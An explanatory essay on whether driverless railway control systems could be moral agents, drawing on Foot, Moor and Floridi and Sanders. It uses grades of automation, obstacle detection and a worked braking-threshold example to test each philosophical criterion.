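# Whether an Autonomous Railway System Can Be a Moral Agent: The Criteria for Machine Moral Agency

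## What a moral agent is, and why driverless trains raise the question

A moral agent is something whose conduct is subject to moral standards and which can be responsible for what it does. A normal adult human is the standard example. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever be one. Automatic railways are a good test case because their control systems start, stop and route heavy vehicles close to people, often with no driver in the cab.

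Railways entered the discussion through a dilemma in *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006). An out-of-control driverless train is approaching a junction, with five railway workers on one track and a child on the other, and the control system has data showing who is on each track. Allen, Wallach and Smit asked how people would want the system to compute where the train should go, and whether they would want it to use those data at all. They suggested that such cases could be "one of the first frontiers for machine ethics", the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. They had in mind airport shuttles and the metros of London, Paris and Copenhagen, and they called the driverless trains of their day "ethically oblivious".

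The junction case adapts one from Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man is on the second, and the driver will kill anyone on the track he enters. Foot compared him with a judge who could stop a murderous riot by framing an innocent man. She asked why people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but the judge may not sacrifice the innocent man.

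Her answer depended on the duties that each of them has. The driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to aid others, and the duty to give aid is generally less strict than the duty not to injure. Both parts of this answer assume that somebody has duties. If the train has no driver, the same number of people are at risk, but it is no longer obvious that anyone at the junction has a duty. The engineers who wrote the software had one when they wrote it, years earlier. The question of moral agency is whether the control system itself has a duty when the points move, and people who agree about where the train should go can still disagree about this.

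Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, later retold the story with a signalman at the switch, which is closer to how railways work, since a train follows the track and cannot steer. The change may matter on Foot's account, because a signalman who leaves the switch alone has not driven into anybody, so his choice looks more like weighing aid to five people against injury to one. An automatic railway that both drives the train and sets the route would be in the position of both the driver and the signalman. Wallach thought it not unlikely that a computer would some day face such a choice, though he cited no railway where one had. The question of agency also arises without so rare an event, for example when a system must decide how hard to brake for an object that may be a person.

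### The basic terms

A moral patient is something that can be wronged, whether or not it can do wrong. A baby on the platform is a moral patient but not a moral agent, because it cannot wrong anyone. The driver of a conventional train is both. The distinction matters for machines too, since whether a control system can be morally responsible for a collision is a separate question from whether engineers would wrong the system by switching it off.

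An intentional state is a state that is about something, such as a belief, a desire or an intention. "Intentional" here has a wider meaning than "on purpose". A platform attendant's belief that the doorway is clear is about the doorway, and it is false if a scarf is caught in the door. A door sensor also goes into one condition when the doorway is clear and another when something blocks it, and it too can be in the wrong one. Philosophers disagree about whether a system of this kind, if it were complex enough, would have beliefs.

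A moral reason is a consideration, such as harm to a person, that counts morally for or against an act. In the doctoral thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) observes that moral reasons typically concern the interests of others, and that the same act can respond to a moral reason or to another kind of reason. An attendant may hold the doors for a man with a stick out of concern for him, or because a trapped stick would make the train late. The two acts look identical from the platform, so it is difficult to infer moral agency from a record of good stops. Gudmunsen adds that a person can respond to a moral reason without being able to put it into words, so a machine's failure to explain itself does not rule out that it is responding to one.

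An entity is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, that is, if there is something it is like to be that entity. A driver who sees a figure on the line feels dread. A forward-facing camera may detect the same figure sooner and more sharply, but that is no reason to think the camera feels anything.

### Four claims about one train

When an automatic train hits a trespasser, people who discuss the ethics of its control system can mean at least four things. They may mean that the system caused harm, as a branch falling on the line can. They may be asking whether it behaved acceptably, that is, whether its braking met the relevant standards. They may be claiming that it represents moral considerations, so that something in the software represents injury to a person and affects what the train does. Or they may be claiming that the system is itself answerable and shares the blame with the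 people who built and run it. Arguments on the subject often shift between these meanings, although each can apply to a system when the next does not.

Allen and colleagues wanted artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents". They put off the question of whether a machine could genuinely be one, and acknowledged that they disagreed among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind. They wrote that an autonomous system that ignorantly causes harm may be no more blameworthy than a toaster that catches fire, although its designers might be at fault. But they thought the system's blamelessness did little to protect the people at risk. To minimise harm, a system has to take account of harmful consequences and select its actions accordingly. This is a safety argument for representing moral considerations in software, and it does not support the claim that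 the software could be to blame.

Moor names the steps in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Even a digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as matters of safety or security. Moor's examples are the cash machine that must pay out the right sum and the cockpit device that warns of another aircraft on a collision path. An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes it as acting from ethics, whereas the cash machine only acts according to ethics. A *full ethical agent* makes such judgements and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal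 adults do.

An ordinary automatic train is an ethical-impact agent, and so is an escalator. The train is also an implicit ethical agent, because engineers designed its control system to protect people by keeping it clear of the train ahead and stopping it from moving off with the doors open. It is similar to the cockpit warning device, except that the train's equipment applies the brakes itself. But the train is not an explicit ethical agent. Its stopping point is calculated from its speed and a permitted distance, and the calculation includes nothing about who might get hurt or how much that matters compared with a late arrival.

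The border between implicit and explicit agents is less sharp than the names suggest. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the two may in some cases differ only in degree, and a railway could gradually move from one to the other. Engineers might add a sensor that tells a person from a plastic bag. Later they might add a rule that accepts a greater risk of passengers falling over when the object is a person, and later still a procedure for weighing such risks in situations that nobody had listed in advance. It is hard to say at which stage "built-in safety rule" stops being a good description.

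Moor expected explicit ethical agents to come in the future. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, still classed most current AI applications, including autonomous vehicles, as implicit ethical agents, reasoning that their moral behaviour consists of hard-coded safety constraints. This is a conceptual judgement, not a survey of systems. Language models challenge it somewhat, because they can write a justification for a moral choice on request, and Moor proposed persuasive justifications as the best evidence of a robot's ethical competence. A conventional train controller does not produce such justifications.

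The step from explicit to full agent is different, because better sensors and more general rules would not obviously bring a railway closer to full agency. Moor defines a full agent by consciousness, intentionality and free will, and does not include answerability. Anyone who argues that a train cannot be answerable because it is not a full agent therefore needs the further premise that answerability depends on those features, and most of the dispute is about that premise. For robots that fall short of full agency, Moor proposes that people could hold them causally responsible and then repair them. Railways already do this with faulty door units, without regarding the repair as punishment.

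In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) argues that Moor's weaker "ethical agents" are not agents at all. The objection has some merit, since a watch with good effects is an agent in roughly the sense that bleach is a cleaning agent. Calling the ordinary train an implicit ethical agent is harmless as long as nobody takes it to mean that the train is partly a moral agent.

### Control, knowledge and lasting capacity

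Responsibility for an act is usually thought to require control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions. The person must have a causal connection with the outcome, normally with some control over it. She must know of the possible consequences and be able to consider them. She must also be able to choose freely, which she cannot do if outside forces completely determine her actions. A driver whose brakes fail because a fitter left a valve shut has no control over the collision that follows. A driver who passes a signal that wrongly shows green controls the train but does not know of the danger. Neither driver is to blame, though someone or something else may be.

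An automatic train has control in the engineer's sense because the system's commands operate the motors and brakes. Gudmunsen reports that some philosophers also require autonomy or free will for control, while others require a capacity to respond to reasons. The knowledge condition is normally easier for people to meet than the control condition, but a control system can store an accurate measurement of the distance to an object on the line without any awareness that someone may die.

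Excuses of this kind apply to single acts and do not remove a person's moral agency. The driver whose brakes failed was a moral agent throughout. Gudmunsen calls moral agency a "resilient status" that children grow into, that a coma or dementia can take away, and that otherwise survives almost anything. A person who ignores every moral reason still has it, as does a prisoner in chains who can do nothing that anyone could praise or blame him for, because moral agency depends on capacity. A train therefore would not become a moral agent by stopping for a child once, and one bad collision would not show that it could never be one.

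The capacity must also be broad. On Gudmunsen's definition, a moral agent can respond adequately to moral reasons in general and can be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions. A robot that could be responsible for cleaning the floor and little else would not qualify. Gudmunsen leaves the threshold open but offers rough equivalence with humans as the least controversial measure. A railway system would have difficulty meeting that measure even if it were conscious, because it controls speeds, doors and routes but never has to decide whether to keep a promise or return a lost wallet. Perhaps something could be a moral agent within one narrow domain, but the comparison with humans gives little help in judging this, because no human moral agent is so limited.

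Some philosophers leave responsibility out of the definition. Gudmunsen cites Christian List, who defines a moral agent as one that can judge its choices right or wrong and respond properly to those judgements. Such an agent might still lack the information or control that responsibility requires. Gudmunsen considers this an eccentric kind of moral agency, and points out that a defender of moral machines who starts from a weak definition can be accused of begging the question. For railways, a stricter definition that requires responsibility is more useful, because after an accident people want to know who is responsible.

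### Three answers

Opinion on whether a machine could meet such a definition falls into three broad camps. One holds that the right behaviour is enough. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, its best-known members, require interaction, independence and learning, but no mental states. They also separate moral agency from responsibility, so part of their disagreement with others is about what "moral agency" means. Moor's comparison with chess seems to favour this camp. A chess program plays well without consciousness because it receives the relevant information and processes it well, and a robot might make moral decisions in the same way. The comparison makes it plausible that a machine could reach good moral decisions, but it gives less support to the idea that a machine could be answerable for them, because a program can win at chess without being to blame for its mistakes.

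A second camp holds that machines could be moral agents if they met further conditions. Gudmunsen, who belongs to this camp, requires intentional states, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy, but not consciousness. On this view, no existing artificial system is a moral agent. The usual obstacle is that a system that responds to moral reasons does so in ways its designers set, and so lacks autonomy.

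Members of the third camp hold that no machine can qualify. The usual grounds, which Wallach lists, are that robots lack consciousness, free will, moral sentiments or a conscience. Gudmunsen warns that some philosophers start from the intuition that robots are not moral agents, then refine the conditions until adults meet them and robots don't. Conditions chosen that way cannot count as evidence against robots. The better arguments make two claims, which Moor separated in 2006 when he discussed the "bright line" that many people draw below full ethical agents. The first is that only full ethical agents are ethical agents, and the second is that no machine can become one. A philosopher can accept the first and doubt the second. Many writers on artificial moral agency require consciousness, but that requirement permanently excludes railway control systems only if no such system could ever be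 conscious.

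## How a driverless railway makes its decisions

Several systems control an automatic railway. Some keep trains apart, others drive them or run the timetable, and people in a control room supervise. To judge whether the railway could be a moral agent, we need to know which part determines what a train does when someone is in danger, and how much of that engineers set in advance.

### Grades of automation

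Railways rate automation from 0 to 4 on the grade of automation (GoA) scale, which comes from the international standard IEC 62290. The grade depends on how a railway divides four basic functions between staff and equipment (Erskine and Milburn, *Digital Train Control*, 2019).

| Grade | Driving | Watching the track | Doors and boarding | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, on sight | Driver | Staff | Staff |
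| 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 2 | System | Driver | Staff | Staff |
| 3 | System | System | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
| 4 | System | System | System | System, with staff in a control centre or near the line |

*Automated metros*, a guide from UITP, the international association of public transport operators, gives a tram in street traffic as its example of grade 0 automation. RATP Group's *Helping you navigate the city easily with automated metros* defines grade 4 as trains running with no staff on board while people monitor them remotely.

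The grades measure how much work staff do, so they are a poor guide to how sophisticated the equipment is. RATP, the Paris operator, tested automatic operation as early as 1952, long before neural networks could be trained to recognise pedestrians, and opened a fully automated line in 1998. Erskine and Milburn therefore distinguish automatic systems, which carry out rehearsed actions according to pre-defined rules, from autonomous systems, which have to respond to situations their instructions may not cover. By this definition, most driverless metros are automatic.

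### One train movement

A grade 4 metro train waiting to leave a platform cannot move until the interlocking, the equipment that controls points and signals, provides a route. The interlocking receives a request for the route and reports of where other trains are and which way the points lie. If the route is clear and the points are in position, it outputs a movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a stated place. Otherwise, the train stays where it is. The interlocking follows fixed logic that engineers write for each track layout and test before the line opens.

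Peleska and colleagues (2022) designed an autonomous train controller as a thought experiment. It relies entirely on the interlocking to keep trains apart, so its obstacle detector only has to look for people, fallen trees, cars and other things that should not be on the track. An interlocking also normally locks the points in front of an approaching train, so with conventional equipment nobody would have the choice in the junction case.

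Automatic train protection (ATP) supervises the movement once it begins. Wheel sensors and beacons between the rails provide the train's speed and position. ATP combines these with the movement authority and the speed limits to calculate the highest speed at which the train could still stop in time. It applies the brakes if the train exceeds that speed and otherwise sends no command. This rule is also fixed. Because a failure could kill people, designers have to build ATP to safety integrity level 4 (SIL 4), the strictest of the four levels that railway standards set for how rarely a safety function may fail.

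Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. It uses the timetable, the permitted speeds and the exact stopping point at the next platform to send commands to the motors and brakes. Mint's *Chennai Metro Phase II* describes a Hitachi Rail system that calculates suitable speeds in real time so that trains can run about 90 seconds apart.

Fixed control rules are enough for this, but ATO is also the layer where engineers could most easily allow machine learning. Peleska and colleagues would accept a learned strategy for saving energy, and would certify ATO to a lower level than ATP, because ATP would keep the train safe even if the strategy were bad. A learned program could therefore drive a train all day without being able to take it past the end of its movement authority. Anyone who proposed that program as a moral agent would have to admit that the most important safety decisions are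 outside its control.

The doors need a separate check before departure. Where a metro has platform screen doors, fixed logic again permits the train to start once signals confirm that the train doors and platform doors have closed. A grade 4 train that stops at open platforms needs more than this. In Peleska's design, cameras and trained image classifiers distinguish adults, children and baggage carts, and the train stays put while anyone is still boarding or standing dangerously close. Railways can also give the task to people. Chennai's control centre will operate the train doors once trains run without staff on board, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chennai Metro To Launch Driverless Train Services By Mid 2027*.

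Traffic management covers the whole line. It uses the timetable, the position of every train and the current delays to send route requests to the interlocking and timings to ATO. Planners write the timetable and the priorities, software applies them, and a dispatcher can usually overrule the software. When a late train and a punctual one need the same junction, the priorities determine whose passengers wait, which is a small matter of fairness that people normally decide months earlier.

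Control centre staff deal with whatever the other layers cannot. They receive alarms, camera pictures and calls from passengers, and they can stop the service, send colleagues to a train or, on some systems, drive it remotely. These decisions are human choices in the ordinary sense. Peleska's controller hands over to a remote driver if it loses a vital function such as obstacle detection. If there is no remote driver, the train waits for a driver to board. So even in its design, a grade 4 train depends on people when its automation fails.

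### Closed metros and open lines

On a typical metro, none of these layers needs to recognise a person on the track, as a driver would, because the line is built to keep people off it. The line runs in tunnels or on viaducts, fences and intruder alarms protect any other sections, and platform doors separate passengers from the trains. Erskine and Milburn say that this makes it relatively easy to automate all four basic functions.

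On an open line the driver has far more to do. Erskine and Milburn list trespassers, animals, fires beside the line, floods, road vehicles, level crossings and track workers, and note that the British manual for train drivers is 948 pages long. If the railway removes the driver, some other part of the system has to detect these things.

The European Train Control System, the standard form of train protection on European main lines, was not originally designed to handle obstacle detection, according to Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026) in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation Incorporating EU-RAIL Results*. Their project in Czechia adds software between the standard equipment and the new automation, so that a detected obstacle can lead to braking without changing the core of the protection system. The test vehicle carries cameras, laser scanners and infrared sensors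 to look for cars on unprotected crossings and livestock near the track.

Peleska and colleagues confine learning to this kind of perception. Their detector identifies an obstacle and its distance, and a conventional program then selects one of three responses. If the obstacle is far away, the train slows with its ordinary service brakes, on the assumption that the obstacle will move. If it does not move, the train brakes to a stop. If the obstacle is too close for the service brakes, the train uses its emergency brakes. The learned component affects what the controller registers as being on the track, but not how the train should respond to it. This makes certification easier, because engineers can check the response in the traditional way. It also means that the network learned nothing from its images about how much a person matters.

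### Why learned perception is hard to certify

Engineers show that conventional railway software is safe by writing a specification and demonstrating that the program meets it. A trained network has no complete specification. Its safety also depends on whether the training images were varied enough, and the European railway standards give no guidance on how to judge that. When Erskine and Milburn reviewed the general standard for safety electronics in 2019, it advised against using artificial intelligence for any function above SIL 1, three levels below what ATP requires.

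Testing cannot cover every case, because people and objects on the track can appear in an unlimited number of shapes, postures and lighting conditions. Testers have to divide the possibilities into classes and assume that if the system detects a few members of a class, it will detect the rest. Peleska and colleagues warn that a network may not group images as people do. A tester may count a man standing and a man crouching with a coat over his head as two examples of a person on the track, while the network may have learned to detect only upright figures. A network can also give the right answer for the wrong reason, such as the background of a picture, or change its answer after a tiny change in the image.

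Their remedy is redundancy, with two channels that examine the track by different methods, such as a camera and a radar. The system treats the track as clear only if both channels classify it as clear. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if one channel also misses a tenth of the obstacles that the other misses, the joint failure rate is one in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. The safety case therefore depends heavily on showing that the two channels do not fail together. Peleska and colleagues propose statistical tests for this, and expect bad weather to be detectable because it would degrade both sensors at the same time.

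They conclude that freight trains and metros built this way could pass an evaluation under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard written mainly for autonomous road vehicles. They do not think high-speed passenger trains could, because the experimental evidence for obstacle detection only covers speeds up to 120 km/h. They are judging a design on paper, and no authority has approved a train based on their judgement.

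Data are another difficulty. In a small check reported in *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation*, H, McD and colleagues (2025) used a public set of railway images and a standard detection model to look for green signals in British camera images taken from 400 m away. They got no valid detections. At 125 mph a driver should be able to see a signal between about 220 and 440 m before reaching it, so 400 m is a realistic distance. The check shows that researchers cannot assume a public dataset will work at railway distances. It was very limited and covered only signals, so we cannot conclude from it that a purpose-built system would miss a person.

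Misses and false alarms also have different consequences. Peleska and colleagues count a miss as a danger and a false alarm only as a loss of availability, meaning a delay. This is reasonable for a freight train. On a crowded metro, a false alarm that triggers the emergency brakes can throw people to the floor, so engineers cannot assume that a more sensitive detector is safer.

### What runs without staff in 2026

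Unattended metros are now common. At the end of 2023 they covered 2,279 km in 60 cities, or 11% of the world's metro length, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Their length had grown by 75% since 2020, mostly because of new lines in Asia. RATP Dev's more recent *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* gives more than 2,300 km, but it relies on a market analysis from February 2024, so the total is probably higher now. Chongqing, for instance, opened the first section of a fully automated express line on 12 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's mountainous Chongqing debuts driverless urban rail express line* (2026).

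Some new driverless lines open with staff on board. The first section of Chennai's second metro phase opened on 11 October 2026 with equipment designed for grade 4, but two operators ride on each train. The metro plans to withdraw them by mid-2027, and officials have been testing about 120 safety scenarios.

The United States has fewer such lines. KSL's *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, describes Honolulu's elevated railway as the country's most extensive automated transit system. Its project director said that automation had caused no crashes or injuries there, and that a person is more likely than the system to overlook an open door. Washington could run trains on one line without a worker in the cab from 2033 at the earliest, and Los Angeles has proposed an automated line under the Santa Monica Mountains.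 Both plans include platform barriers. The president of the Transport Workers Union objected that passengers would have to evacuate themselves beside an electrified rail. His objection concerns emergencies, which even grade 4 railways leave largely to people.

Grade 4 operation is rare on open lines. The main exception is Rio Tinto's AutoHaul project, which runs iron ore trains through remote parts of Western Australia. Erskine and Milburn report that its safety case satisfied the national rail regulator, but that the project had not resolved every problem of watching an open track.

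Driverless passenger trains on open lines are still being tested. Claij's (2026) *Siemens toont haalbaarheid van volledig autonome trein* reported in September that Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners had shown that grade 4 is technically possible on regular track. The train, fitted with obstacle detectors, prepared itself for service and travelled without a driver from the depot to its departure station. Mediafax's *Tren fără mecanic, testat cu succes în Germania* notes that this does not mean commercial service is about to start, because standardisation and authorisation are still to come.

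Moscow is testing a grade 4 suburban train on open track, according to *Russia Puts Fully Self-Driving Train on Open City Rails* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Sputnik says one person in a control centre watches up to four trains and steps in only if something goes wrong. The Czech project planned trials for early 2026 on a 20 km regional line. Gurnik and colleagues describe these tests but give no results.

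In *From Urban Rail Perspective* (2026), Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research programme, names grade 4 as its target for scalable automation by 2030. Earlier targets are a reason for caution. In 2019 Deutsche Bahn hoped for driverless operation by 2023, and the French operator SNCF hoped for fully autonomous trains by 2025.

### The braking case

This hypothetical example uses illustrative numbers and ignores reaction time. A driverless train is travelling at 80 km/h, which is also the top speed of Chennai's new trains. Its sensors detect an object on the track 220 m ahead that may be a person or a plastic sheet. The train can brake hard or gently.

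A train that slows at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Here *v* is 22.2 m/s. Braking at 1.3 m/s² stops the train in about 190 m, 30 m short of the object, but standing passengers may fall. Braking at 1.0 m/s² is easier on the passengers, but the train needs about 247 m to stop, so it reaches the object at about 26 km/h.

In Peleska's design the choice would be simple. The object is too close for gentle braking, so the train brakes hard, and nothing in the calculation represents the passengers. Engineers could instead write a rule that compares the two risks:

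Brake hard when *p* × *H* > *C*.

Here *p* is the probability that the object is a person, *H* is the harm that hard braking avoids if it is, and *C* is the expected extra harm to passengers from braking hard. *H* and *C* must be on the same scale, so let *H*, the harm of hitting a person at 26 km/h, be 1. If hard braking does on average a fiftieth as much harm, *C* is 0.02, and the train should brake hard whenever *p* is above 2%.

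If the software estimates the probability at 5%, the expected harm avoided is 0.05, which is more than 0.02, so the train brakes hard. At 1%, it brakes gently. If the probabilities are accurate, the rule, working as intended, will cause the train to hit a person in one out of every hundred such cases.

The threshold is *C*/*H*. If *H* is 1, *C* might be 0.002 on a nearly empty train and 0.05 on a packed one, giving thresholds of 0.2% and 5%. The nearly empty train would then brake hard for an object with a 3% chance of being a person, while the packed train would brake gently. Somebody could defend this because more people are at risk on the packed train, but the person on the track might reasonably ask why his safety should depend on the time of day. Somebody could just as easily enter a value of *H* below 1 for trespassers, which would be even more controversial.

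The case makes the train choose once and for all, but a real train could brake gently for about seven seconds, cover 130 m while its sensors got a better view, and still stop just short of the object by braking hard over the last 90 m. The dilemma is therefore most serious when the object is still unclear after those seven seconds, perhaps because of fog, or when it appears late. However, a reaction time of about 1.4 seconds would use up the whole 30 m margin that the train has when it brakes hard from the start.

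People would choose *H* and *C* before the train entered service. The operator and its safety engineers would have to propose values, using whatever data they had on injuries from hard braking, and a regulator would have to accept the safety case containing them. They might let *C* vary with a measurement of how full the train is, but they would still have written the formula. Only *p* would come from the train's sensors at the time, and even *p* would depend on training images that people had collected and labelled.

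Engineers still make this choice if they leave *H* and *C* out of the software. A detector must reach some level of confidence before it reports an obstacle, and if engineers set that level at 50%, the train will ignore an object with a 30% chance of being a person. In effect, they have decided that a 30% chance does not justify hard braking, perhaps without discussing the passengers. Peleska and colleagues observe that railways used to rely on the driver to apply laws and ethical rules, and that an autonomous controller must now apply them, so somebody must check that it does so correctly. If the values of *H* and *C* are explicit, the regulator can at least check those.

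The control centre could contribute little to the decision. At 80 km/h an unbraked train covers 220 m in about ten seconds, and a controller watching several trains would need part of that time to find the right screen. A driver in the cab could judge the shape ahead for herself, probably without any numbers. On the driverless train, if an engineer had raised *C* from 0.02 to 0.05 the previous winter, that change would have reversed the outcome for any object with a 3% chance of being a person.

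## Whether interaction, independence and learning are enough

Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) gives the most permissive account of machine moral agency, which requires neither free will nor mental states. If they are right, a railway might qualify as a moral agent with equipment engineers already know how to build.

### The three conditions

Floridi and Sanders describe anything that changes as a set of possible states, with rules for moving between them. A metro door, for example, can be open, closing or closed, and a rule may take it from closing back to open when its edge meets an obstruction. To be an agent, a system must be able to interact, act independently and learn.

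*Interactivity* means that the system and its surroundings can act on each other. The door is interactive because a passenger's arm can stop it and it can push the arm.

*Autonomy* means that the system can change its state without a direct prompt from outside. A door that closes when an internal timer reaches 25 seconds is autonomous in this sense. This is much weaker than moral autonomy, which requires acting on one's own reasons or principles.

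*Adaptability* means that the system's interactions can change the rules by which its state changes. A door that began to close more slowly at one station after it was often obstructed there would be adaptive, but a door that simply reopens whenever it touches something is not, because it applies the same rule every time.

Let *s* be the system's state, *x* an input from outside and *f* the rule that gives the next state, so that *s*′ = *f*(*s*, *x*). The system is interactive if *x* affects it and it affects its surroundings. It is autonomous if *s* can change without any input, and adaptive if experience can change *f*.

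Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if it can cause moral good or evil, and they count any agent capable of such actions as a moral agent. They imagine two agents, H and W, who each monitor a hospital patient, make decisions about her care and revise their procedures based on earlier treatments. H kills the patient and W cures her. One agent is human and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who cannot tell which is which should accept that both are moral agents.

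This conclusion needs a further premise. A shopkeeper who cannot tell a forged banknote from a real one should not conclude that both are real, because the difference may lie in something he has not examined. Floridi and Sanders would answer that a system is an agent only relative to a chosen description. Most of their argument therefore depends on how they think people should choose descriptions.

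### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is a set of observables, which are the features somebody records about a system, each with a range of possible values. A passenger might record when a train arrives and how full it is, while a fitter might record its brake wear and door faults. Both describe the same train correctly, but only the fitter's records would help explain a brake failure.

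The level can determine whether something is an agent. Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it may face, and the coloured beads in each box represent the possible moves. The operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position and makes that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. If it draws or wins, he adds beads of the same colours, and more of them for a win. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

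Someone who watches Menace play a single game sees that it is interactive and autonomous, but doesn't see it learn. Someone who watches a long series of games sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is also adaptive, and is therefore an agent. A third observer, who can see the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions, finds that the number of beads changes but the instructions don't. Floridi and Sanders accept that Menace is not adaptive at this level, and so is not an agent.

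The same reasoning applies beyond matchboxes to any machine that learns by a fixed procedure. Suppose the machine's rule *f* depends on stored numbers *θ*, such as counts of beads or the weights of a neural network. An observer who cannot see *θ* sees *f* change as the machine learns. If she could see *θ*, she could treat it as part of the state and write one fixed rule, (*s*′, *θ*′) = *F*(*s*, *θ*, *x*), that covers both acting and learning. Under that complete description the machine is not adaptive, however well it learns.

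Human drivers might be in the same position. If a scientist knew the whole state of a driver's brain and the laws by which it changes, he could describe her learning with a fixed rule too. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether this is possible. If it is, the driver would not be an agent at that level either. They could accept this, since they think agency always depends on the level, but the result is uncomfortable because people do not normally think that a driver would stop being an agent because somebody found out how she learned to brake.

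### A metro, a learning train and a network

Most driverless metros have fixed logic. They are interactive, because the interlocking receives route requests and sends trains permission to move. They also seem autonomous to a passenger on the platform, because the doors close and the train leaves with no visible prompt. An engineer who counted the clock and the timetable as inputs would describe the departure as a response to them. Neither would see the interlocking or the train protection change its rules in service, so these metros fail the test of adaptability.

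But suppose the passenger keeps records for five years. Trains at her station become overcrowded, and some months later they start to run more often because a planner has read the passenger counts and rewritten the timetable. The same thing happens at another station. If she records only crowding and train times, the metro seems to have revised its own rules through experience, and it now meets all three conditions.

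A train that uses a neural network to detect obstacles raises the same problem less obviously. Suppose it misses crouching figures in March but detects them in June, because engineers have collected pictures of the misses, retrained the network and installed the new version. Someone reading only the operating record could conclude that the train improved with experience, but the maintenance log shows that engineers improved it. A train that adjusted its own weights every night, using that day's images, would be a better candidate for adaptability. Even then, an engineer who recorded the weights and the updating procedure would find that the train was following one fixed procedure, as with Menace.

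A whole railway network includes planners, dispatchers and maintenance staff as well as equipment. Floridi and Sanders count organisations as agents at a suitable level, because they interact with employees and other organisations, make internal changes and adapt their strategies. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) suggests that governments, companies and other groups probably contain more moral agency than the lives of millions of individuals. A network that changes its boarding rules after an injury is adaptive, even to an observer who has all its software, because nobody has a complete rule for how its staff change their minds. But the staff do the adapting, so this is weak evidence that the automation is an agent.

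The verdict for each system depends on what the observer records:

| System | Behaviour seen from the platform in one day | Operating record over several years | Software, stored data and how each changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-logic metro | Not an agent | An agent, if the record omits the planners | Not an agent |
| Train with updated perception | Not an agent | An agent | Not an agent |
| Whole network, with staff | Not an agent, unless its rules visibly change that day | An agent | An agent, because of its staff |

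All three can injure people, so wherever the table has "an agent", Floridi and Sanders would also count the system as a moral agent.

They deny that this makes agency a matter of taste, because some levels suit a purpose better than others, and people can compare them by how informative they are and how well they fit the data. For modern software they favour a level that leaves out the code, because users normally have no access to it. This fairly describes a passenger's position. After a collision, however, investigators would want the event log, the network's weights and its update history. The most informative level for their purpose is one at which the learning train is not an agent.

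Defenders of the account could reply that engineers can have all of a network's weights without understanding them. The engineers may still have to test the network to find out whether it detects a man with a coat over his head. They might reasonably describe such a train by its test results, and at that level of description it does adapt. But the train's agency would then depend on how little engineers understand it, and better tools for interpreting neural networks could end that agency without any change to the train.

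### The threshold test

Once something counts as a moral agent, Floridi and Sanders judge it by a threshold. Someone chooses a function of the observables and a maximum value for it, called the tolerance. The agent is morally good if the function stays within the tolerance and morally evil if it does not. For a spam filter, the function could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly.

"Evil" implies no malice here. *Artificial Evil*, an earlier paper by the same two authors, starts from the traditional division between moral evil, which human agents produce, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes. They thought that harm from autonomous software fitted neither class well, so they called it "artificial evil".

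As an invented railway example, suppose the function is the share of door closings that trap a passenger, and the tolerance is one in 100,000. A train that traps one passenger in every 200,000 closings over its working life is well within this tolerance. But if it makes 400 closings a day and traps its first passenger on day 100, its rate at that point is one in 40,000, and it counts as evil. If it traps nobody else for another 150 days, the rate falls to one in 100,000 and the train counts as good again, although nobody has altered the door.

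Setting a minimum period before judging the train would remove this oddity. Floridi and Sanders allow one for a game-playing program, which they would judge only after it has had time to learn. Such a period is harder to justify for train doors, since passengers would be exposed to the system's mistakes while it learned. Floridi and Sanders also offer a stricter version of the test, in which an agent is evil if any of its actions violates the threshold. Under that version, one trapped passenger could be enough to make a train evil, even if its record was otherwise excellent.

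The choice of function matters as much as the tolerance. In the braking case, a rule that works as intended will still sometimes let the train hit a person. The train is then evil if the function counts only people hit on the track and the tolerance is zero, but it may be good if the function measures expected harm to everyone, including standing passengers. Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The train does not have to represent the function or the tolerance, so it can pass the test without any moral consideration influencing what it does.

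### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or bad. It is also responsible, and can deserve praise or blame, only if it has the right intentional states. They think blaming a machine would be ridiculous. They use "mind-less morality" to mean the morality of agents considered without regard to their mental states.

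One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person. The dog is the source of something good, although it treats the search as a game. Another is Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were. The dog is a better comparison for a train, because Oedipus was an adult who could be responsible for many things and had an excuse for these. His case therefore cannot show that something incapable of responsibility is a moral agent.

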